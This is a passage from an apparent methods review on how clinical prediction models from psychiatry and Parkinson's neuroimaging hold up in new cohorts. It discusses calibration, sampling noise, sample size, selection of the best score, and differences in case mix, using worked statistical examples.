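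The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current reporting guidance for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Under its 27-item checklist, researchers should report calibration as well as ranking, and describe how the new cohort differs from the original one in setting, eligibility, features and outcome. They should also provide the full model, as a formula, code or a file, so that others can use it to make predictions, and report any changes they made to it for the new patients. The checklist sets no minimum performance, so a study can comply with every item even if its model is useless.

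### Antidepressants in two countries

In *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested both retrained and frozen models. They started from a study by Nie and colleagues (2018) that used data from STAR*D, a large US trial of depression treatments, to predict which patients would still be depressed after two treatments.

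They first rebuilt the workflow and trained new models on STAR*D, using 13 combinations of model and feature selection. They measured each combination by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among patients with the outcome and the accuracy among those without it. Balanced accuracy was higher than in the original for all 13, ranging from 70% to 73%, compared with 64% to 71%.

Nunez and colleagues reasonably call this a successful replication, but their test was probably easier than the original one. Nie and colleagues tested their models on patients from three of the 14 trial centres after training them on patients from the others. The newer version of the dataset did not identify the centres, so Nunez and colleagues tested on a random fifth of all patients. They also report that some of the original scores are more than 30 standard deviations below their own. Those standard deviations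 come from repeating the analysis 100 times on the same dataset, so they mostly leave out the variation due to which patients happened to join the trial.

For the second test, Nunez and colleagues trained models on 3,024 STAR*D patients and applied them without refitting to 180 patients in CAN-BIND-1, a Canadian trial. They had to train new models on the shared features instead of using the ones Nie and colleagues had published, because CAN-BIND-1 had only 100 of the 480 features and lacked the clinician-rated depression scale. They predicted remission (a final score of five or less on a self-rated depression scale) and response (a fall of at least half in that score). The table gives the results for random forests.

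| Outcome | AUC within STAR*D | AUC in CAN-BIND-1 | Share with outcome, STAR*D | Share with outcome, CAN-BIND-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 0.82 | 0.83 | 42.8% | 23.9% |
| Response | 0.78 | 0.69 | 58.6% | 35.0% |

The other four kinds of model showed the same gap in Canada, with AUCs of at least 0.79 for remission and at most 0.70 for response. With 63 responders among 180 patients, the AUC of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.043 and a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.77, so the fall from 0.78 is probably real.

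The smaller set of features doesn't explain the fall, because within STAR*D the 100 shared features predicted response slightly better than all 480. Nunez and colleagues suspect differences between the patients. The Canadians were about five years younger on average, and 50% had an anxiety disorder, compared with 16% in STAR*D. But one trial recorded psychiatric history by questionnaire and the other by interview, so part of the difference in anxiety rates may come from the measurement. Remission may also be easier to predict across trials because it depends on a fixed threshold. A patient in any country who starts close to a score of five needs little improvement to reach it.

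Even the remission result only measures how well the model ranks patients, because the main results do not include calibration. Nunez and colleagues trained each model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so the predicted probabilities suit a population in which half the patients reach remission. In CAN-BIND-1, only 24% did. Dividing the predicted odds by 3.2 roughly corrects for this, and turns a predicted 50% chance of remission into about 24%. A Canadian doctor could have used these models to rank patients by their chance of remission, but probably not to tell them what that chance was.

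### Antipsychotics across several trials

Chekroud and colleagues reported a much worse result in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024). They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients. Their models predicted outcomes well in the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in the others. Training on four trials and predicting the fifth did not help. They kept each model unchanged when applying it to a new trial, so the study directly tests whether a fitted model works on different groups of patients. It did not test any model that someone else had published.

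In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) reran the code for random forests and one definition of remission with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. They retrained the models in this reproduction to test whether the conclusion depended on the choice of seeds. The overall figures hardly changed, from 0.737 and 0.537 to 0.735 and 0.539. Vos and colleagues do not clearly label these pairs, but they are probably the balanced accuracies within trials and in left-out trials. Results for some individual trials changed substantially, including those for the trial in older adults.

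Vos and colleagues conclude that the study fell short on three kinds of reproducibility, including whether others can reach the same conclusion. That seems too harsh, because the main conclusion held almost exactly if the figures mean what they appear to mean. But their results show that "the original model" can be ambiguous even when the code and data are public, because training with a different random seed produces a different model. Anyone who wants others to test a frozen model should therefore share the fitted model file as well as the code.

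The gap between 0.737 and 0.537 also overstates the effect of changing trials. The 0.737 comes from the scenario without validation, in which the models are scored on the patients they were trained on, so part of the gap is overfitting. Isolating the effect of the new trial requires comparing the score there with a cross-validated score from the original trial.

Other models of psychosis have transferred better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models based on clinical and social data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. When models from each cohort were tested on the other, balanced accuracy for remission was 63.5% to 65.7%, compared with 62.4% to 69% within the cohorts. Predictions of symptom severity correlated with the true values at 0.4 to 0.5. This performance is modest,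 but it is evidence of transportability because the two groups were at different stages of illness.

The number of features may account for some of the disagreement. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, predictions from a model with 33 informative features generalised from a training set of only 384 patients, but when the researchers added many uninformative features, predictions did not generalise even from 1,414 patients. Extra features encourage overfitting, which would look much like the pattern Chekroud and colleagues found. A model's failure across trials is therefore not enough to show that outcomes in schizophrenia depend on the setting.

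### Models based on brain scans

Nguyen, Raval and colleagues also tested their Parkinson's models outside PPMI. Their 2020 preprint, *Predicting Longitudinal Disease Severity for Individuals with Parkinson's Disease using Functional MRI*, contained no external test, but they added one for the published version, using the Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers Program, a database of the US National Institutes of Health. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which R² was above 0.5 at Year 1 and they reported no results for the other times.

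It is unclear whether the original team froze its models before testing them on external data. The abstract of *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and neuroimaging baseline measures* mentions validation on an external dataset, and Germani and colleagues write that the team evaluated its models there. Both descriptions suggest that the models were frozen, but neither rules out refitting.

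Whether the model was frozen or refitted matters because R², unlike AUC, falls when predictions are poorly calibrated. Severity at Year 1 had a standard deviation of about 22 points in the original cohort, so if a frozen model's predictions were all 10 points too high, R² would drop by about (10/22)² = 0.21. An R² above 0.5 from a frozen model would therefore be good evidence that its predictions were at about the right level in the second database. The same result from a refitted model would show only that the procedure for building the model worked again.

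Either way, the test gives little evidence that the scans help prediction, because the Year 1 predictions relied heavily on baseline severity. In the preprint, baseline severity was not an important predictor at Year 4, so the scans may have mattered more then, but there is no external result for that year.

Nguyen and colleagues also left out each PPMI site in turn, training on the other sites and predicting for the one left out. This is a milder test than using a new database, because all eight sites used Siemens scanners with the same settings. Germani and colleagues report that the models did well at Years 1 and 2, but worse than in the main analysis at baseline and Year 4, the same two targets whose scores proved fragile in the later repeat.

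*Antagonistic network signature of motor function in Parkinson’s disease* has a more informative design. The researchers built models of motor function from how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They used scans of 71 patients at one Chinese hospital, then tested the models on three other groups:

- 45 patients from the same hospital, whom they had set aside because of large head movements;
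- 60 patients from another Chinese hospital with a different scanner;
- 60 mostly white patients from PPMI.

A model that passes the first test but fails the second has a problem with the new hospital or scanner, not just with new people. However, the researchers chose their final model partly for how well it generalised, so its scores in these groups are somewhat optimistic, for the same reason that the best of 12 scores in one cohort is. An unbiased estimate would need another group.

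### When a sound finding fails the test

The main objection to this criterion is that an unchanged model can fail for trivial reasons, such as the scanner in the earlier example that read two units too high. A doctor could not use that model as it stood, but its failure would not show that the scan measurement is unrelated to severity.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that when a model fails, researchers can change it in small steps and see which step repairs it. The smallest step is to re-estimate only α, which raises or lowers every prediction. In the two-hospital example, this turns predicted risks of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% into about 6%, 14%, 27% and 50%, which match the observed rates. The next step is to re-estimate β as well, and the last is to refit every coefficient.

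| Result on new patients | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ranking holds, and a new α repairs the predictions | A constant shift in the measurements, or a more or less common outcome |
| Ranking holds, but β is well below 1 | Overfitting in the original model, or a weaker link in these patients |
| Ranking fails, but a refitted model predicts well | The features are still informative, but the original coefficients don't suit these patients or measurements |
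| Ranking fails, and refitting doesn't help | The features don't predict the outcome here, or there are too few patients to refit the model |

If a linear model predicts w₀ + Σwⱼxⱼ and a new scanner adds a constant δⱼ to feature j for every patient, every prediction changes by Σwⱼδⱼ, so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. A constant offset therefore cannot explain a fall in a linear model's AUC at a hospital with a single scanner. It could explain a fall if the hospital has several scanners with different offsets, or if the model uses decision trees, because a shift can move some patients across a tree's cut-off but not others.

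Coding errors produce a different pattern. Suppose the original study recorded the side with worse symptoms as 1 for right and 0 for left, and the new clinic does the opposite. The coefficient for that feature then has the wrong sign for the new data, and no change to α or β will fix it. If researchers refit only that coefficient and the intercept, the coefficient should be about the same size as before but with the opposite sign. That would be a strong hint to check the codebook before concluding that the model is at fault.

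To make these repairs, researchers must know the outcomes of some new patients, which for a one-year prediction means waiting a year. They should then score the repaired model on patients they did not use to repair it. Estimating α takes relatively few patients, but refitting a model with more than 100 brain regions takes far more patients than most clinics have.

Recalibration can therefore support the original finding even though the model did not work unchanged. If a model needs only a new α, its features and their relative weights have held up in new patients, which retraining the model could not show. But a hospital using the published version would have treated 123 of 200 patients who were not going to get worse.

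## How much cohort size alone can move a score

A repeat study that matches the original in everything except the number of patients can still get a different score. A small test set makes the score noisy, and a small training set makes the model worse. Researchers who try many models on a small cohort and report the best one tend to publish a score that is too high. A small repeat can also miss a real signal. Some of these effects raise the score and others lower it, so no single adjustment corrects for size.

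### Noise in the test score

Another sample of patients would give the same model a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this sampling error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For an accuracy p measured on n people,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an AUC of A, measured on m people with the outcome and n without it, a common approximation by Hanley and McNeil is

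SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) )

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.5, it simplifies to the earlier formula for a useless model. For a correlation, researchers use the conversion to z described earlier for prediction intervals, and z has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

The table gives 95% intervals for typical scores. The AUC intervals are for cohorts in which half the people have the outcome, and the intervals in the last column are calculated by treating R² as a squared correlation.

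| People tested | Accuracy of 75% | AUC of 0.75 | Correlation of 0.50 | R² of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60–90% | 0.57–0.93 | 0.17–0.73 | 0.03–0.53 |
| 100 | 67–83% | 0.65–0.85 | 0.34–0.63 | 0.11–0.40 |
| 500 | 71–79% | 0.71–0.79 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.19–0.32 |
| 1,000 | 72–78% | 0.72–0.78 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.20–0.30 |

Shu and colleagues' AUC of 0.795 for white matter came from 44 test patients. If half of them had progressed, the standard error was 0.068 and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.93. The closest repeat had an AUC of 0.523, which is lower by about 2.4 standard errors of the difference. Noise in the two test sets could produce a gap this large, but not often.

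These formulas describe the best case, in which a finished model is tested on independent people. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows that cross-validation on brain scans is noisier. With 100 people and a true accuracy of 75%, the formula gives a 90% interval of 7 points either way. The interval was at least 10 points either way when Varoquaux compared cross-validated accuracies on real brain data with accuracies on data set aside. Part of the extra error comes from training, because a different sample also produces a different model. The 642 neuroimaging studies that Varoquaux collected had a median sample size of only 89.

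Error bars based on the spread of scores across cross-validation folds are too narrow, because the folds overlap. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to AUC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a finished model on at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Even with 100 patients who have it and 100 who don't, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of 0.07 either way. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. In one of their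 examples, a model that predicts pain from brain imaging and other measurements had an R² of 0.40 in 53 people, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval to a total width of 0.1 would take 886 people.

### The Parkinson's scores

At Year 4, the best fALFF model that Germani and colleagues trained had an R² of 0.41 in 30 patients. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, r is 0.64 and Fisher's z is 0.76. The standard error of z is 1/√27 = 0.19, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.38 to 1.14. This corresponds to correlations from 0.36 to 0.81 and R² from 0.13 to 0.66. A tolerance of 0.15 around 0.41 covers only 0.26 to 0.56, which is much narrower than the range expected from sampling error alone.

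The original scores are not much more precise.

| fALFF target | Original patients | Original R² | 95% interval | Best of 12 in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | 0.242 | 0.09–0.41 | 0.205 |
| Year 1 | 53 | 0.558 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.717 |
| Year 2 | 45 | 0.463 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.529 |
| Year 4 | 33 | 0.152 | 0.00–0.42 | 0.411 |

All four intervals extend more than 0.15 above the original score. The Year 1 and Year 4 results, which are too high to meet Germani and colleagues' tolerance, are both close to the upper end of their intervals.

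The intervals above are a rough guide and probably too narrow. They treat R² as the squared correlation, but the two are equal only when the predictions are well calibrated, and R² can be negative on unseen data. Cross-validated predictions also depend on one another, and choosing the best of 12 models shifts the centre of the interval upwards. *The out-of-sample R²* comes with code that estimates the standard error of R² directly.

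Comparing two studies takes more people than measuring one score, because both scores are noisy. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* uses a formula for the number of people needed to reach a chosen standard error:

n = 4R²(1 − R²)² / SE²

For an R² of 0.25, this makes the standard error 0.75/√n. The difference between two independent studies of the same size has a standard error √2 times as large. A gap of 0.15 therefore exceeds sampling error when

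1.96 × √2 × 0.75/√n < 0.15

which requires about 190 people in each study. With 82 in each, luck alone could produce a gap of up to 0.23, and with 30 in each, up to 0.38.

### When the studies share patients

That calculation assumes that the two studies have no patients in common. If they share patients, much of the sampling error cancels, as in the earlier example of two models built from the same psychology papers. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of the two scores,

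SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂ )

For two studies of equal size, the figure of 190 people falls to 190 × (1 − ρ), or about 38 if ρ is 0.8. When the studies share only some patients, ρ is multiplied by n₁₂/√(n₁n₂), where n₁₂ is the number of patients who are in both.

The Parkinson's repeat overlapped heavily with the original study, including at least 91% of the original patients at every visit. If the Year 4 scores of 0.152 and 0.411 came from separate groups of patients, they would be only 1.3 standard errors apart. With ρ at 0.75, they are 2.6 standard errors apart, so a change in the scan features, the clinical ratings or the choice of model would more likely explain the difference.

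The true ρ is unknown here, and estimating it would require both teams' predictions for each patient. The two winning models were of different kinds, which probably lowers ρ. But the overlap means the same tolerance can be too strict for a repeat on new patients and too lenient for one on the same patients.

### Learning curves

A model trained on fewer people has less accurate coefficients, so it predicts less well even on a huge test set. A learning curve plots the score against the size of the training set. Researchers can isolate the effect of training-set size only by testing every version of the model on the same people.

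Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, varied both the number of people and the minutes of functional MRI scanning per person. Their features were measures of functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Most of their data came from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a study of young adults, and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study of US children.

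| HCP training set | Correlation with true cognitive scores |
|---|---|
| 200 people, 14 minutes each | 0.33 |
| 200 people, 58 minutes each | 0.40 |
| 700 people, 14 minutes each | 0.45 |

For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of total scanning time (the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person), so doubling the number of people improved accuracy about as much as doubling the minutes per person.

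Longer scans eventually help less. Ooi and colleagues explain this by splitting a prediction into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation from it. With N people scanned for T minutes each, the variance of the average shrinks as 1/N and that of the deviation as 1/(NT), so adding people reduces both variances while longer scans reduce only the second. When total scan time was fixed at 6,000 minutes, scanning 600 people for 10 minutes each gave better predictions than scanning 100 people for an hour each.

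Each extra participant also costs money to recruit. Thirty-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average, 22% cheaper than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. A repeat study with the same number of participants but shorter scans is therefore likely to score lower.

In *From maps to models*, Sadil and Lindquist (2026) used much larger training sets, with up to 10,000 people from the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older adults. They kept a fifth of the data, about 8,500 people, for testing, so noise in the test score was small. Performance kept rising with training size, but models trained on different samples often disagreed about the same person. Even with 10,000 training participants, the reliability of predictions (where 1 means perfect agreement between models) was above 0.5 for only 17 of 74 measures. A repeat study can therefore get a similar overall score while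 giving individuals quite different predictions.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Small training sets lower scores, but small test sets give researchers more lucky results to choose from. Varoquaux showed this with scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session, so no model should have done better than 50%, and then tried almost 50 common combinations of model and settings.

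| Sessions used | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 52% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 4 | 71% |

If 12 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.63 standard errors too high. Near an R² of 0.25, this inflates R² by 0.22 with 30 patients, 0.14 with 82 and 0.04 with 1,000. Real models tested on the same patients have correlated errors, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce these figures by about 30%. The result is of the same order as the average drop of 0.16 that Germani and colleagues saw when they replaced the best of 12 with the nested choice.

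A large repeat of a small study can score lower even with a better model, because selection inflates its score less and this difference can outweigh the improvement from extra training data.

### The chance of confirming a real signal

Power is the probability that a study detects a signal that exists. To detect a correlation with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.8/z)² + 3

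people, where z is the converted correlation. For an R² of 0.25, that is only 29 people. A study can thus be large enough to beat chance but far too small to show that its score agrees with the original to within 0.15, which would take about 190 people in each study. For an R² of 0.02 the formula gives about 390 people, and for 0.01 about 780.

The formula applies to a finished model. When researchers train a model on one cohort and test it on another, power depends on the size of both. *In probing brain-behavior nexus, big datasets are better* (Locklear, 2024) describes how Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues at Yale measured this by drawing training and test sets of many sizes from six neuroimaging datasets. In published studies of this kind, the median sizes were 129 people for training and 108 for testing. Sets of that size were large enough to detect strong signals such as age, but they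 would miss the medium signal for working memory 51% of the time and the weak signal for attention problems 91% of the time. Detecting weak signals may require hundreds or thousands of people.

Sadil and Lindquist found that with 100 training participants, power was below 80% for most measures, and in the UK Biobank it exceeded 80% for only 3 of 220. Their statement that a few dozen people can be enough to detect whether something is predictable therefore holds only for the strongest signals.

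A failed repeat with 9% power is almost no evidence against the original finding, since it would probably have failed even if the finding were true. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* sensibly reports a failed repeat without concluding that brain organisation and personality are unrelated.

### Thousands of people or hundreds?

Brain-wide association studies relate differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data on about 50,000 people to measure how often such associations replicate. Most of their tests examined one brain measurement at a time. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, a typical size for a neuroimaging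 study, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation extended 0.52 in either direction, so two groups of that size could easily produce correlations with opposite signs.

Marek and colleagues counted a replication as successful if a link was statistically significant, in the same direction, in both of two equally large samples. About 5% succeeded with fewer than 500 people in each sample, and 25% with 1,964. This definition is demanding because the first study can also miss the link. They note that the replication rate depends on the square of power. If all links were equally strong, a 25% rate would mean that each study had a 50% chance of detecting a link, so a link found in the first study would replicate half the time.

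Marek and colleagues also tested models that combine many brain measurements. The models' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.46 on average in the training sample but only 0.17 in new people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was calculated without cross-validation and so was not a valid estimate. When they used cross-validation, the inflation disappeared. They also predicted five cognitive measures and age in HCP data. With their preferred method, five of the six measures reached an 80% replication rate and 80% power with 75 to 500 people. With the method Marek and colleagues had used, only three did.

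In their reply, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on ABCD data, which covers 21 sites and a much wider range of families, and on many more traits.

| Study | What it tested | People per sample | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | Single brain measurements, ABCD | Under 500 | About 5% |
| Marek and colleagues | Single brain measurements, ABCD | 1,964 | 25% |
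| Spisak and colleagues | Combined measurements, six traits, HCP | 75–500 | Five of six reached an 80% rate |
| Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues | Combined measurements, 64 analyses, ABCD | 75 | None |
| Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues | Combined measurements, 64 analyses, ABCD | 500 | 14% |
| Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues | Combined measurements, 64 analyses, ABCD | 1,000 | 31% |

Much of the dispute is about which findings to count. Spisak and colleagues ask whether a study of a few hundred people can succeed, and it can if the signal is strong. Even in the reply by Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, general cognitive ability replicated with 200 people for training and 200 for testing. But they are concerned with how many people the field needs to study most traits, including mental health, and even 1,000 is too few for that.

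Marek and colleagues and Spisak and colleagues also define replication differently. Marek and colleagues' replication rate requires both studies to succeed, which keeps it from exceeding the power of either one. In Spisak and colleagues' analysis, predictions of cognitive ability reached an 80% replication rate with 75 people but 80% power only with 100, so their rate cannot require both studies to succeed.

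Both sides are partly right about inflation. Cross-validation removes the bias from scoring a model on its own training data, but it cannot prevent the inflation that comes from working with the same data repeatedly and selecting the models that score best. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues point out that published correlations, mostly between 0.25 and 0.9, look more like their own models' training scores than those models' scores in new people. They also cite a competition to predict autism from scans, in which cross-validated scores kept rising the longer researchers worked with the data, while the models with the best of these scores did worse on unseen data.

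Two studies can both beat chance and still get different scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 and each study tests 500 people. Both results will nearly always be statistically significant, but the two correlations could differ by 0.12 through chance alone. Keeping that difference below 0.05 would take about 2,800 people in each study. A replication may thus need only hundreds of people to beat chance again, but thousands to get a similar score.

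### Why a larger cohort can score lower

Varoquaux found that published accuracies usually fall as samples grow, even though learning curves suggest that larger cohorts should give better models. Selection of lucky results could explain this. So could the greater variety within large cohorts, which tend to combine more hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient.

Suppose a brain measurement correlates with severity at 0.50 when all patients are scanned on the same scanner. If using several scanners increases the measurement's variance by half, the correlation falls to 0.50/√1.5 = 0.41, and R² falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Adding patients will not reverse this drop unless the model can correct for the scanner.

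Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that accuracy for cognitive ability was about 40% lower in ABCD than in HCP, and they stress ABCD's greater diversity. But HCP participants had 60 minutes of scanning each, compared with 20 in ABCD, and Ooi and colleagues' results suggest that shorter scans alone would lower accuracy. Marek and colleagues found that correlations from a single site varied about as much between samples as correlations from many sites, which they credit to ABCD's efforts to make its sites' scans comparable. Pooling data from several sites can even improve predictions, as it did in an autism study that Varoquaux cites.

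In the Parkinson's data, the average R² of the fALFF models fell by more than 0.15 when Germani and colleagues used all 67 patients they had found for Year 1 instead of the 51 who matched the original list. The extra patients should have improved training slightly, but they also changed the cohort's makeup, and Germani and colleagues suspect that differences in baseline severity caused the drop.

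## How differences in age and baseline severity change a score

A prediction score depends on both the model and the cohort. The same model, making errors of the same size, can have a high R² in one clinic and a low one in another because the patients differ in age, severity or other traits. Germani et al. and Arafe et al. include these differences in case mix among their reasons for their Parkinson's results, and the published figures are detailed enough to test that explanation.

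### The same errors, a different R²

R² equals 1 − RMSE² / variance, so it depends on how much the outcome varies in the cohort. At Year 1, the best fALFF model of Nguyen and colleagues had an RMSE of 14.26 points on the severity scale. The table keeps that error fixed and changes only the spread of severity between patients, using three values from the Parkinson's cohorts.

| Standard deviation of severity | Cohort with this spread | R² if RMSE is 14.26 |
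|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | Original study, Year 4 | 0.25 |
| 21.6 | Original study, Year 1 | 0.56 |
| 24.5 | All patients found from the published description, Year 1 | 0.66 |

The model's predictions are typically off by 14 points in all three cohorts, but the highest and lowest R² differ by 0.41, nearly three times the tolerance that Germani and colleagues chose.

Something similar happened within the original study. Its reported fALFF errors at baseline and Years 1, 2 and 4 were close together, at 14.0, 14.3, 13.4 and 15.0 points, but R² was 0.24, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.15. The high R² at Year 1 is a real result, since it is harder to keep errors at 14 points when patients vary more. But it doesn't mean the Year 1 predictions were closer to patients' actual scores than the baseline ones.

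### When the main predictor varies less

The errors need not grow for R² to fall. Suppose a model predicts later severity y from baseline severity x:

y = a + bx + error

If s is the standard deviation of baseline severity and e that of the error, then

R² = b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

If the slope b is 0.78, patients who start 10 points apart are on average 7.8 points apart a year later. With that slope and a typical error e of 14.26, the original Year 1 cohort, where s was 20.9, has an R² of 0.57. With the same slope and error but an s of 15.1, as in the larger cohort that Germani and colleagues found, R² is 0.41. It is lower because patients in the second group started out more alike, so their starting scores explain less of the variation in their later scores.

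A study's entry rules can make baseline severity less predictive. If a trial admits only people with mild disease, baseline severity will predict outcomes less well there than in an ordinary clinic, even if the disease takes the same course in both.

### AUC and age

AUC also depends on how much patients differ. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for a single predictor that follows a normal distribution, with the same spread, in people with and without the outcome:

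AUC = Φ(σβ / √2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictor within each group, β is the increase in the log odds of the outcome per unit of the predictor, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose each extra year of age raises the odds of an outcome by 10%. Age alone then gives an AUC of 0.75 if its standard deviation is 10 years, and 0.63 if its standard deviation is 5 years.

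Age can be a hidden predictor in a model that seems to use something else. Austin and Steyerberg predicted death within 30 days among 9,298 people hospitalised with a heart attack, and age alone gave an AUC of 0.759. Using 33 variables, including age, raised it only to 0.853. Brains change visibly with age, so a model trained on brain scans could predict an outcome like this fairly well by detecting older brains. Its score would then drop in a cohort whose members were all about the same age, even though the disease had not changed.

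Researchers can keep age differences from affecting the AUC by matching the two outcome groups by age, as Shu and colleagues did in their white matter study. The AUC then applies only to age-matched groups. In a clinic, where the patients who get worse may well be older, the same features could have a higher or lower AUC.

### Age and severity in the functional MRI study

At baseline, the cohort that Germani and colleagues matched to the original patient list closely resembled the original cohort. Both had an average age of 62.1 and an average severity of 33.9 points, with standard deviations for severity of 15.8 and 16.1. Differences between the patients are therefore a poor explanation for the drop in the best score for ReHo at baseline, the only target whose best score fell by more than the tolerance, although severity scores seemed to be distributed differently in the two cohorts.

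The follow-up cohorts differed more. The table gives means, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Time | Cohort | Patients | Age | Severity at baseline | Severity at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Original | 53 | 61.9 | 38.0 ± 20.9 | 39.2 ± 21.6 |
| Year 1 | Matched | 51 | 63.0 | 34.1 ± 15.4 | 39.9 ± 22.0 |
| Year 2 | Original | 45 | 63.6 | 40.2 ± 18.2 | 40.9 ± 18.5 |
| Year 2 | Matched | 41 | 65.9 | 35.2 ± 16.1 | 40.7 ± 18.7 |
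| Year 4 | Original | 33 | 59.5 | 34.9 ± 15.7 | 35.9 ± 16.5 |
| Year 4 | Matched | 30 | 63.8 | 26.1 ± 11.4 | 34.2 ± 16.2 |

Baseline severity varied less in the matched cohort at every follow-up, which should weaken predictions that rely on it. Yet five of the six follow-up targets had a higher best score than in the original study. At Year 1, the assumed slope predicts a fall in R² from 0.57 to 0.42, but the best fALFF score rose from 0.558 to 0.717. These results are evidence against Germani and colleagues' suggestion that the differences in baseline severity might explain why their scores at Years 2 and 4 differed from the original ones.

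The Year 2 results are even harder to explain this way. The fALFF and ReHo models used the same 41 patients and the same clinical information, yet the best fALFF score rose by 0.07 and the best ReHo score fell by 0.13. A change in the patients' baseline severity could affect the two sets of models somewhat differently, but it would not obviously move their scores in opposite directions. Choosing the best of 12 noisy scores is a simpler explanation.

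### Missing patients with impossible ages

The differences in the table are also too large for the few missing patients to have caused. If the 30 matched patients at Year 4 had the same baseline scores in both studies, the other three must have averaged

(33 × 34.9 − 30 × 26.1) / 3 = 123 points

The same calculation for the other follow-ups, and for age, gives the following averages.

| Time | Missing patients | Required age | Required severity at baseline | Required severity at follow-up |
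|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 34 | 137 | 21 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 40 | 91 | 43 |
| Year 4 | 3 | 16.5 | 123 | 53 |

Parkinson's disease hardly ever starts in the teens. Three patients with baseline scores around 123 would also have raised the standard deviation of the original Year 4 cohort to about 30, well above the reported 15.7. Germani and colleagues used a different scan visit for four patients, but the visits they could compare were only one or two years apart, which would barely change an average age.

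The required follow-up scores, by contrast, are ordinary. The two studies' severity figures therefore seem to match at follow-up but not at baseline. Average severity rose by one point in four years according to the original figures, but by eight in the matched cohort. The two teams probably used different records or definitions for some of the baseline figures, and their patients may also have differed. There could be simple mistakes in a published table too. If the original figures are wrong, baseline severity may have varied less than they imply, and there may be no real difference in case mix that could explain the results.

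### Adding patients to the cohort

Germani and colleagues' run on the larger cohort is a cleaner test because they kept the rest of the workflow the same. Average R² changed by more than 0.15 for only two targets, falling for fALFF at Year 1, as described earlier, and rising for ReHo at Year 4. The best combination still beat chance every time.

Baseline severity, which the researchers suspect caused the fall at Year 1, was nearly the same in the larger cohort (33.4 ± 15.1) and the matched one (34.1 ± 15.4). Their own statistical test found no significant difference in severity scores between the two cohorts at baseline or Year 1.

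Differences in outcomes are more likely to explain the change in score. The 67 patients in the larger cohort include all 51 in the matched one, so the figures for the other 16 can be calculated. At baseline, these 16 averaged about 31 points with a standard deviation of 14, similar to the other patients. A year later, they averaged 43 points with a standard deviation of about 32. Some of them must have changed a great deal, and baseline severity could not have predicted those changes well. In such a small group, one or two extreme scores might account for the spread.

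Case mix is a better explanation at Year 4. The larger cohort varied more at baseline (a standard deviation of 13.9 instead of 11.4) and at follow-up (19.8 instead of 16.2). If the errors had stayed the same size, the wider spread at follow-up would have raised an R² of zero to 0.33. This fits the rise for ReHo, but the fALFF models used the same patients and their average R² changed by less than 0.15.

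### Disease stage in the white matter study

The closest cohort that Arafe and colleagues could build had 32 patients per group at stage 1 and 40 at stage 2, compared with 47 and 25 in the original cohort. They consider this a possible reason for their lower AUC, because progression depends on disease stage.

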